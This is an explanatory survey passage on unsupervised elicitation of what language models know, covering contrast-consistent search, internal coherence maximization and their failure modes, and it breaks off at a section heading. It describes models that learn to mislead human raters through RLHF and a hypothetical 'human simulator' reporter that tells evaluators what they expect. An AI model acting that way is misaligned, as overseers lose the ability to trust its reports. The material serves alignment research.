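# Whether truth stays the most salient consistent feature as language models scale

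## What unsupervised elicitation is and what it assumes about truth

Unsupervised elicitation means trying to get a language model to report what it knows about a task without giving it any correct answers for that task. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a passage of text continues. After this training it is called a pretrained model, or base model, and developers usually train it further on human examples and ratings until it behaves as an assistant. To predict text well, the pretrained model has to learn a great deal about subjects such as arithmetic, geography and medicine, and elicitation tries to bring out that knowledge. Because an unsupervised method has no correct answers to learn from, it searches for a set of answers that are consistent with one another and stand out inside the model, and assumes that they are true. This assumption can fail because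 a model that learns from what people write also learns a lot about what people wrongly believe.

"Knows" here is shorthand for having whatever in a model's weights makes its predictions about the world consistently correct. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) use the word this way in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and set aside the philosophical dispute about machine belief.

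### Why human labels stop working

Training on human labels works as long as the labels are right. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways it can fail. A model trained to imitate people learns their errors along with their knowledge, and a model trained to earn high ratings learns to produce whatever raters approve of, including false answers they cannot tell are false. Because the fault lies in the training objective, Burns, Ye and colleagues do not expect larger models alone to fix it.

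Experiments support the worry about ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares ordinary training on human approval with training on a reward that tracks correctness. With the correctness reward, answers improved while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval rose much more with the ordinary reward, but people also accepted wrong answers more often.

Good labels become even scarcer as tasks get harder. Experts specialise more narrowly as problems get more technical, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) argues that some solutions will be impossible for any one person to check in full, though a specialist can often still rule out a wrong option.

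In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The annotators were right about 60 percent of the time. The label-free method reached 80 percent, the same as training on the correct answers, while prompting the model with the annotators' labels failed to bring out its full ability. The experimenters could check these scores because the bloggers had stated their gender, but nobody can check the score on the tasks for which people most want elicitation.

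### The human simulator and the direct reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the central worry with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the owners approve the sequences whose forecast video looks good. Some of those sequences end with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera, so that the video still looks good. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the swap or tampering into account, so the network already contains the information the owners need.

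The obvious remedy is to attach a second output, a reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The owners train it on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence and hope that it carries over to the rest. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct reporter (Christiano and colleagues call it the direct translator) takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
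- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person watching would conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer on every scene that people can judge, so their training loss on those scenes is identical. They differ on scenes that would fool a person, which are the ones the owners need help with. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

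Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved this formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system could learn to predict, every system capable enough to perform optimally under that evaluation becomes an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is perfect throughout training but would err in some situation outside it, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This second result assumes that the training method doesn't favor any system over others that perform equally well, so a method that did, perhaps by examining their internals, could avoid it.

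Christiano and colleagues considered whether a preference for simplicity would favor a direct reporter over a human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct reporter needs only something like a dictionary from the network's concepts to human ones, which ought to be shorter. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so past some point the simulator could become simpler. This is a worst-case argument. They reject a proposal once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they do not say how likely that situation is. Still, the argument gives a specific reason to doubt that what holds for small models will hold for large ones.

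They also considered checking a reporter's answers against one another across many scenes, which would force a dishonest reporter to give consistent answers. They suspect that some dishonest strategy would always pass this check, though they call their argument far from conclusive.

Unsupervised elicitation trains a model without labels from human evaluators, so no label rewards the model for copying an evaluator's mistakes. However, it cannot remove the human point of view that the model learned from the text it was pretrained on.

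### Reading an answer from inside a model

Each layer of a language model turns a sentence into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers, and sentences that are alike in some respect often lie on the same side of that space. A feature is a property of the input that one can read from the activations, such as the language of the text or whether a film review is favourable. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space, so that the further a point lies along it, the more of the property the sentence has.

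A probe reads a feature from a model's activations. It usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1: p = σ(θ·φ + b), where φ is the list of activations, θ the list of weights (which fixes the direction), b the constant and σ the function that does the conversion. Fitting θ to sentences marked true or false is routine, and the result is called a truth direction. The probe may instead follow something closely related to truth, such as how likely the sentence is to appear in print.

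Without labels marking answers as true or false, a probe needs another criterion to find the direction that represents truth. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on the model's activations to give opposite, confident scores to opposite answers. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for labels that are consistent and predictable from one another according to the pretrained model, without probing its activations.

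### Truth, best estimate, common belief and character

The truth depends only on the world, but a model's best estimate of it also depends on what the model has learned and what information it has in front of it. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the actual state of affairs, and honest if no other answer is more probable given the system's own picture of the world. A system that sees only temperature, rainfall and wind speed can answer honestly and still be wrong about whether the sun was shining. Friedl and colleagues also prove that in suitable environments the honest and true answers coincide once a system is capable enough and has the evidence to infer the answer. Otherwise, elicitation can recover at most the system's best estimate, and a "truth" feature in a model means one that follows this estimate.

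Some evidence suggests that capable models have a fairly stable best estimate. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then tests how much of that belief's predictive power remains in a single reply when the model is asked for a probability. For the best models, over 90 percent remains. Weak models do much worse, and their behaviour also fits the inferred belief less well. However, a stable estimate could still be consistently wrong or copied from common opinion.

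What people believe can differ from what is true, and tracking it helps a model predict text. A human-belief feature tracks what people would say is true, whether or not it is. What a particular character would say can differ from both. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) consider a model that says the Earth orbits the Sun but asserts the opposite when playing Aristotle. Their probes suggest that a role-play prompt changes what the model says much more than it changes the model's internal representation of truth. So a model can represent a character's view and its own estimate of the truth at the same time.

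### Coherence and salience

Suppose a method must label four statements as true or false. The third is a popular misconception, encouraged by the phrase "the dark side of the Moon". The character is an ancient astronomer who believes the Earth is at the centre of the universe but understands the phases of the Moon.

| Statement | Truth | Common belief | Ancient astronomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth goes round the Sun. | true | true | false |
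| The Sun goes round the Earth. | false | false | true |
| The far side of the Moon is always dark. | false | true | false |
| The far side of the Moon gets sunlight. | true | false | true |

The first two statements exclude each other, and so do the last two. Each column in the table marks one statement in each pair true and the other false. Of the sixteen ways to label four statements, four pass this check. The table omits one of these four, the labeling that marks every true statement false and every false statement true. With n such pairs, 2ⁿ labelings pass.

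It is therefore easy to avoid contradiction. Someone could toss a coin for each of a hundred pairs and never contradict themselves, but ninety-nine of the results would not help predict the hundredth. Coherence, as used here, requires answers to be predictable from one another as well as free of contradiction. The astronomer's answers are coherent because anyone who has seen the verdict on the Sun can make a fair guess at the verdict on Mars. Common beliefs are also coherent, though they predict one another a little less consistently. A stance is a coherent set of answers that one can attribute to some source, such as the model's own best estimate, the public, a political group or a character.

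Coherence alone is not enough for a search to choose among stances. The search chooses by salience, which is how readily a method finds a feature when nobody has told it what to look for. Wen and colleagues tested salience separately from coherence. They built pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one containing the word "sun", and asked a pretrained model only which poem was better. Although this rule is perfectly coherent, their method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects the quality of a poem to the sun.

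The salience of a feature varies with the prompt, the data and the model. Farquhar and colleagues ran unsupervised probes on questions that invite common misconceptions, and accuracy rose on one large model when the prompt asked for literal answers free of popular myths. The effect was less systematic on other models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant features to a set of mathematics problems. Adding a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most methods, while changing the grammatical tense lowered it by less than two for most.

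### The assumption as a chain

For an unsupervised search to return the truth, four things have to hold together:

1. The model computes whether the input is true.
2. It represents the result simply.
3. It represents few other stances as simply.
4. Truth is the most salient of them.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a model to be able to judge whether a statement is true, and to actually do so while reading it. They say it is unclear when these conditions hold. For example, a network might play chess very well without connecting that skill to the sentence "White is winning".

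Simple representation matters because a small probe that can't separate true from false when fitted with labels won't be able to do so without them. For a method such as ICM, which works through the model's predictions, the nearest counterpart is that the model should be able to learn the concept from a few labelled examples. The growing dictionary in the vault story particularly threatens the assumption of simple representation.

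Researchers disagree about how many rival stances a model represents in a simple form. Burns and colleagues expected few other features to be consistent in the way truth is. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because keeping track of superstitions and of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help in predicting internet text. The number matters because a person could inspect three candidates and choose among them, but with thousands it is much more likely that one is more salient than the truth.

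Burns and colleagues found encouraging early evidence that truth is salient. They could sometimes find an accurate direction from a single question paired with its two opposite answers. But their datasets asked about things like the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, which people can judge well. On such questions, the truth and informed human opinion give nearly the same labels, so high accuracy cannot show which of them the probe had found.

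These failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. When a model has not worked out the answer, or has stored it in a tangled form, a search will often find nothing stable, and a careful user may notice. When another stance is more salient than the truth, the search meets its own criteria but returns a confident, coherent set of wrong answers. Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure and warn that, without correct labels to check against, it may stay hidden until the method fails catastrophically.

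## Contrast-pair probes and why consistency alone does not single out truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, relies on the fact that if "yes" is the right answer to a clear question, "no" is the wrong one. CCS looks for a direction in a model's activations that satisfies this rule across many questions. However, choosing the right answer to each question by coin toss would also satisfy the rule, so something besides consistency must explain why CCS finds the truth when it does.

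### How the method works

Suppose the task is to tell whether film reviews are favourable. CCS first turns each review into a contrast pair, which is two copies of the same question with opposite answers. One text might read "A dull, overlong mess. Is this review positive or negative? Positive", and the other is identical except that it ends in "Negative". One of the two is true, but CCS gets no label showing which. It runs the model on both texts, x⁺ and x⁻, and records the activations at the end of each.

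The texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and a search for a prominent difference would probably find the last word first. CCS therefore averages the activations of all the texts that end in "Positive" and subtracts this average from each text's activations, then does the same for the texts that end in "Negative". Both groups then have an average of zero, so the last word alone no longer separates them.

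This step works best when the two answers are right about equally often. If nine reviews in ten are favourable, most texts in the "Positive" half are true, and subtracting their average also removes much of what marks them as true. If truth and falsehood each move the activations one unit in opposite directions, the variance along the truth direction falls from 1 to 0.36. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail without this balance, so the choice of questions had brought some information about the answers into the original experiments.

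CCS then trains a probe, p = σ(θ·φ + b), on the adjusted activations. Training changes θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two scores add up to one. A probe could get zero by giving every text a score of 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, penalizes the probe unless at least one score is close to zero. Burns and colleagues trained probes from ten random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and chose the first answer if the result was above one half.

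The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one. They also described a way to decide without labels, which uses "and" to join two statements that the probe puts at opposite ends. The combined statement must be false, so whichever end the probe puts it at is the false end. This would catch a probe that had every answer backwards, but it would not separate truth from common belief, because people who accept one claim and reject another also reject the two together.

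In 2022, CCS gave encouraging results. It answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly across ten datasets and five models that were all far weaker than today's. Asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer gave 67.2 percent, while a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Probes trained on one task often worked on quite different ones.

Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question. For UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the result is not clear evidence that the model kept its knowledge despite a misleading prompt. The prompt may simply have been unfamiliar to the model.

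### What the loss leaves open

A few sample scores show which probes the loss can tell apart.

| Score for "Positive" | Score for "Negative" | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe classifies the review as favourable in the first row and unfavourable in the second, with the same loss. Each question contributes to the loss separately, so reversing the answers to any of them leaves the total unchanged. With N questions, there are therefore 2^N equally good labelings. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets, which gives 2^600 labelings, a 181-digit number.

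The loss therefore measures only part of coherence. It compares each answer with its opposite but never compares answers to different questions, so it cannot penalize a labeling whose answers don't help predict one another.

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems about this. The first is that a probe can minimize the loss by answering according to any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe gives the first completion a score of h and the second a score of 1 − h. The scores add up to one and the smaller one is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

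A real probe never reaches exactly 0 or 1, because σ only produces values in between. The second theorem therefore starts from any probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, a new probe replaces both scores p with 1 − p. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer, but their sum still differs from 1 by 0.1. The new probe gives the desired answers at the same loss as the original.

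The second proof needs a small correction to the confidence term. The original term is small when either score is near 0 but not when both are near 1, so a probe that gives every text 0.6 has a loss of 0.40, twice that of a probe that always gives 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues use the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) instead.

Both theorems describe what a probe of any shape could do. They do not establish that a linear probe can produce an arbitrary labeling, or that training would arrive at one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. In their view, the outcome depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and there is no general reason to expect any of these to favor truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, also argue on conceptual grounds that such methods are unlikely to succeed, and found that the probes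 failed to generalize in very basic ways. CCS could still work if a linear probe could produce only a few of the 2^N labelings and truth was among them.

### How much a linear probe narrows the choice

A linear probe chooses the first answer when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). Since σ is increasing and b is the same for both texts, this happens exactly when θ·d is positive, where d is the activations of x⁺ minus those of x⁻. The points where θ·d is zero form a flat boundary through the origin, and the answer to each question depends on which side of it d falls.

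In two dimensions this is very restrictive. Ten questions give ten arrows on a sheet of paper, and turning the boundary through a full circle produces at most 20 of the 1,024 possible labelings. With nine dimensions, ten questions can receive almost any labeling. The only two that remain out of reach are those that give the same answer to every question, because subtracting the averages makes the arrows add up to zero. (This assumes that the arrows have no other exact relation to one another.)

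A low loss also requires the two texts in each pair to lie about equally far from the boundary on opposite sides. Guaranteeing this for any labeling takes roughly twice as many dimensions as questions, and activations often have that many. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, gives 1,024 dimensions for UnifiedQA and 4,096 for GPT-J, another of the models from 2022. With 600 questions in a single wording, a linear probe on GPT-J could fit practically any labeling with almost no loss. Burns and colleagues used about nine wordings of each question, which restricts the probe more because the same answer has to fit all nine.

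Roger found that CCS probes are often inconsistent on questions outside the training set, scoring both completions of a question as true or both as false. Their loss on these questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe would get by giving every text a score of 0.4. Yet their answers were mostly right, because the true completion usually got the higher score. The probes' accuracy carried over to new questions much better than their consistency, which training had optimized.

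An arbitrary labeling of the training questions would not carry over to new questions. To predict answers to those, a rival to truth has to be something the model represents, and in a particular form. Suppose, for example, that the rival is based on whether a review mentions the director. A probe that reads this directly gives both completions the same score, and the last row of the table shows the resulting loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to give a high score when the review mentions the director and the text ends in "Positive", and also when neither is the case. A linear probe cannot build this from one direction for the mention and another for the ending, because the four combinations are like the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The model's activations must already contain the combination along a direction of its own.

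Truth has this form too, since a completion is true when the review is favourable and the ending is "Positive", or when neither holds. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found that models linearly represent many combinations of this kind, even for unrelated pairs of features, although most such combinations would be useless. One explanation raised in the discussion is interference, in which a model may represent one feature slightly differently when another is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Others in the discussion expected these accidental combinations to be much less salient than features the model has a use for, though Marks did not find it obvious why they would be. Low salience would keep CCS from finding most of the strange labelings, but CCS could still find the beliefs of the public or of a character, because these help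 a model predict text.

### The direction of greatest difference

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency term. It finds the direction along which the differences d vary most across questions, known as the first principal component, and sorts the questions by which side of zero they fall on along that direction. The subtraction removes whatever the two texts have in common, including the subject and style of the review. It leaves whatever changes with the answer, and truth is an obvious candidate.

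This simpler method reached 70.1 percent accuracy, against 71.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS, and suggest that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance. Guessing would score 50 percent, so a fairer comparison uses the gains over guessing, which are 20.1 and 21.2 points. The simpler method achieves about 95 percent of CCS's gain.

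Variance is an imperfect measure of salience because rescaling a direction in a network doesn't change the network's behaviour if later layers compensate. Burns and colleagues therefore tested a third method, which looks for a direction where the differences form two tight, well-separated clusters, regardless of scale. It scored 70.2 percent. In these models, true and false completions differed widely from each other and also formed clear groups.

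The principal-component method and CCS also tend to give the same answers. Two unrelated methods that are each right 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of yes-or-no questions, because both would be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests on several models and datasets, the two methods always agreed more often than unrelated methods of the same accuracy would.

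This agreement is partly built into the mathematics. Let a and b be the positions of the two texts in a pair along some direction. The variance of their difference is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The first two terms are large when the positions are widely spread, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when a and b move in opposite directions, which resembles consistency. So the principal-component method gives some weight to opposite scores, though it does not separately require consistency.

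In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) separated the two influences by training probes on one term of the loss at a time. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and five datasets on which CCS does well. Average accuracy on each dataset was between 81 and 100 percent with the confidence term alone, and between 60 and 70 percent with the consistency term alone.

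The consistency term does badly alone because it is easy to satisfy along directions where the activations barely vary. Every score there is close to 0.5, so any two scores add up to about one. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with a wide spread, which brings it closer to the first few principal components. Burns and colleagues added this term to rule out a trivial solution, but it also makes the probe favor salient features.

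### Where consistency helps

Consistency does make a difference in some cases. Schouten and Bloem repeated their tests with activations from the full stop after the answer instead of from the answer itself. On three datasets, the first principal component then scored 51 to 56 percent, little better than guessing, while CCS scored 92 to 98 percent. The second component tracked truth on two of these datasets, and the fourth did on the other. The first component probably captured something that varied a lot overall but did not reverse between the two texts of a pair.

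Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should look for directions that are consistent relative to how much the activations vary along them. This search can exclude even a very prominent feature if the feature stays the same when the answer changes, but the criterion doesn't help exclude a feature that reverses with the answer, such as agreement with another person's stated opinion.

In that situation, salience determines which labeling CCS finds, and the results of repeated training runs fit this. If the loss alone determined the result, runs from different random starting points could end almost anywhere among the 2^N labelings. Roger ran CCS ten times per dataset and found roughly the same direction each time, at least where accuracy was high. He then repeatedly reran CCS, each time restricting it to directions orthogonal to those it had already found. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only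 from 92 to 91 percent after the first removal and declined slightly over 20 rounds. At least 20 directions therefore separated true from false about equally well on these questions, and their accuracy on easy questions cannot show whether they would still agree on hard ones.

Probes with random weights averaged 75 percent accuracy on some of the easier datasets. This is partly because a probe's true and false labels are swapped if that raises its accuracy, so a probe that is right a quarter of the time counts as right three quarters of the time. But the high accuracy also means that the contrast pairs had made the distinction between true and false prominent before training.

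A CCS probe that classifies answers accurately in one context can fail in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports 100 runs of CCS on Google's Gemma 3. In 70 of them, the probe classified at least 90 percent of new factual questions correctly when nothing came before the question. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance on general facts, calling true answers false more often than true. The CCS loss does not reveal such a reversal, because a probe with all its answers backwards can be just as consistent and confident.

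Schouten and Bloem also found a naturally occurring feature that competed with truth. Each question in the COPA dataset describes an event and asks which of two other events is the more plausible cause or effect. CCS averaged 59 percent accuracy on it, and its best run reached 68 percent. To find out why, they ranked every direction by its relative consistency. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as a host's guests being gracious or going hungry. The two options often differ in pleasantness, so it reverses within a pair just as truth does. The second direction matched the correct answers 70 percent of the time.

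Their ranking also scores each direction by how strongly it reverses within the pairs. When several scores are high, a user can tell that more than one feature is competing. But Schouten and Bloem had to read the most extreme examples to recognize the top direction as sentiment, and they needed the correct labels to identify the second as truth.

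## Internal coherence maximization: labels that predict one another

The CCS loss treats each question separately, so it cannot distinguish labels that follow a pattern from random ones. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores all the labels together by how well a pretrained model can predict each one from the others, and searches for the set of labels that scores highest. The same model then learns the task from these labels, either through fine-tuning or from examples in its prompt.

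### The score

ICM presents every task as a series of claims to mark true or false. In a mathematics task, each item contains a problem, a proposed solution and the words "I think this Claim is", and the label is the next word, "True" or "False". To score a label, ICM fills the prompt with all the other items and their current labels, adds the item in question, and records the probability that the model gives to the label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the labeled set D:

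P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other items and their labels)

Here xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. A log probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise, so the sum is close to zero when each label is nearly certain given the rest.

Giving every item the same label would also make the labels predictable, since after a hundred items marked "True" the model will expect another. ICM therefore subtracts a count of contradictions, I(D), and the full score is:

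U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

Labels contradict each other if they mark two different answers to one problem as correct, or if they rate response A better than response B and also B better than A. The weight α usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims about what is more harmless. Two compare lying with honesty and two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code, each pair in both orders. The rules allow four labelings. Two of them treat honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code, as the harmless options, so the label for one comparison does little to predict the label for the other. The other two follow a pattern, with either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating as the harmless options. The model assigns a higher probability to honesty and correct code because it has learned what "harmless" means. CCS has no way to choose between these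 two patterns.

### The search

The mathematics task has 2,560 training items and so 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labelings, far too many to score. ICM borrows from simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse result, often at the start and rarely towards the end, so that early mistakes do not trap it. It works as follows:

1. Give eight random items random labels and repair any contradictions.
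2. Pick an item. Unlabeled items that could contradict a labeled one have priority, but the search can also return to an item that already has a label.
3. Give the item the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every permitted combination of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new labels if the score has risen. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep them with probability exp(Δ/T).

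The temperature T starts at 10 and falls to 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n, with a minimum of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 10 points has a 37 percent chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 0.04 percent chance at the thousandth.

The repair is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is weak. With α at 50, one contradictory pair lowers the score by no more than a fall of 0.04 in the sum of logarithms would. ICM must also make the repair before comparing scores. Otherwise a correct new label that contradicts several wrong ones could lower the score, and ICM would tend to reject it instead of correcting the others.

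The search starts with labels on only some items, because with none the model has too little context to understand the task, and with labels on every item the search often gets stuck. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell only moderately because later steps corrected the early mistakes.

### Where salience enters

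Farquhar and colleagues objected that many prominent features meet the consistency requirement. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer. Labels score well on it only if they express a single concept that the model can infer from examples, and very few of the 2^N consistent labelings do.

This deals with arbitrary labelings, but the objection also covered features such as a character's opinion, which a model may infer from examples as easily as truth. Suppose ICM has to label four statements about popular misconceptions. The probabilities in this table are invented.

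| Labels follow | Probability of each label | Sum of logarithms | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 |
| Truth | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 |
| Common belief | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 |

ICM rejects the coin tosses, but it also prefers common belief to the truth. Neither set contains a contradiction, so predictability decides between them.

Adding more questions would make the search return common belief even more reliably, because with 400 labels at the same probabilities, the gap between truth and common belief grows from 0.47 to 47. The result depends on salience, which for ICM means how easily the model picks up each stance from examples.

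### How well it works

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for the mathematics problems (GSM8K) and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. In the Alpaca task, the model judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The table gives the percentage of test items answered correctly with each source of labels and with CCS.

| Task | Correct labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
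|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human labels) | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of each probe's two readings, which favors CCS. But ICM could change the whole model through fine-tuning, while CCS only fitted a linear probe, so the difference does not come from the scoring rule alone.

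TruthfulQA is the most relevant of these tasks because its questions invite false answers that many people believe. ICM's accuracy of 90.9 percent with the 70-billion-parameter model suggests that truth was more salient for that model than the misconceptions were. (With the 8-billion-parameter model, ICM fell moderately short of correct labels.) But people have written a great deal to debunk these misconceptions, so labels based on well-informed human opinion would be much the same.

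The consistency check may also have raised the TruthfulQA result by leaking information about the correct labels. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check required two answers to a question to share a label exactly when their correct labels matched. If one answer is obviously false to the model, the check can settle the labels of other answers to that question that the model is unsure about. Wen and colleagues describe a weaker rule, that two different answers cannot both be true. They also found that removing the check made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, so such a leak probably explains only part of the accuracy.

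On Alpaca, a label counts as correct if it matches the majority opinion of four people. ICM did better than training on single annotators' labels, which is evidence that it can average out individual errors. But this comparison could not show whether ICM avoids errors that most people share, because the majority opinion would contain them too. The gender task has an independent standard, and by that standard the annotators' training labels were right only 53.8 percent of the time, even though they contained no contradictions.

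Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant from the pretrained model behind Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The usual form of ICM has to fit every labeled item into one prompt, which is impractical with long documents. They therefore split the data into parts, trained a copy of the model on all parts but one, and used it to relabel the part left out. They used the resulting labels on 5,000 pairs of responses to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained from human labels. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Wen, Ankner and colleagues summarized an earlier version of the study in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025). That version started from the weaker Claude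 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant trained without human labels outperformed the one trained with them. Both comparisons rely on a reward model's scores, so they reveal little about mistakes that the reward model would also make.

ICM's search method helps explain why it failed the test with poems about the sun. From enough correct examples, a model could probably learn that the better poem is the one that mentions the sun. But ICM starts with a few random labels and then adds whichever label the model assigns the highest probability, so little in the search would shift the model from its existing standard for a good poem to whether the poem mentions the sun. A user who did not know the correct labels might well have received a coherent ranking by some other standard.

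### What produces the gains

Wen and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, and the model learned considerably less from them than from ICM's labels. This suggests that ICM doesn't succeed just because pretrained models tolerate a few wrong labels. ICM's mistakes probably fit a pattern that the model already recognizes, whereas random mistakes obscure it. This fit helps when the pattern is close to the truth, but it should also make a coherent set of false labels easy to learn.

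Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of the method. Without the consistency check, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca item the same label, but it rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods that do not calculate mutual predictability. In the simplest, the prompt contains examples with random labels, which show the model the format of the task. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy within one percentage point of what correct examples achieved, so a better method could gain almost nothing through prompting. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61 percent with random labels and about 68 percent with correct ones.

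Bootstrapping closed most of the remaining gap. The model labels some items, then labels items again with those first labels as examples in its prompt. One round was enough to raise accuracy substantially on the gender task, but GSM8K took two. Enforcing consistency also helped a lot. When two solutions to a problem gave different answers, Shrivastava and colleagues marked as true only the one the model was more confident in. On GSM8K and Alpaca, though not on TruthfulQA, fine-tuning on the model's first guesses with this correction worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels.

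These results suggest that ICM's elaborate search adds little on these tasks. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping may increase it indirectly. Each new label is the one that the examples in the prompt make most probable, which is also how ICM chooses labels. Shrivastava and colleagues also built a version of mutual predictability for probes and found that it performed about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both methods searching for a wide gap between two groups of activations. In a probe, then, predicting labels from one another is close to what the confidence term of CCS already does.

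They had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and the original settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 items. Someone without correct labels to check against would not have known when to stop the search. They also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts that may have lowered some of the baseline scores. On the gender task, they measured about 75 percent accuracy with no examples, compared with the roughly 65 percent that Wen and colleagues reported, which leaves much less for any method to elicit.

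How closely unsupervised training matches training on correct labels also depends on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around ten percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases they either didn't improve or fell to between 50 and 55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size, but their explanation would also apply to it. A large set of correct labels probably teaches the model something new, whereas elicitation can only bring out what the model has already learned.

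Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting as a lower-compute substitute for ICM and found that it lost accuracy on data with features more salient than truth.

### When opinion is the target

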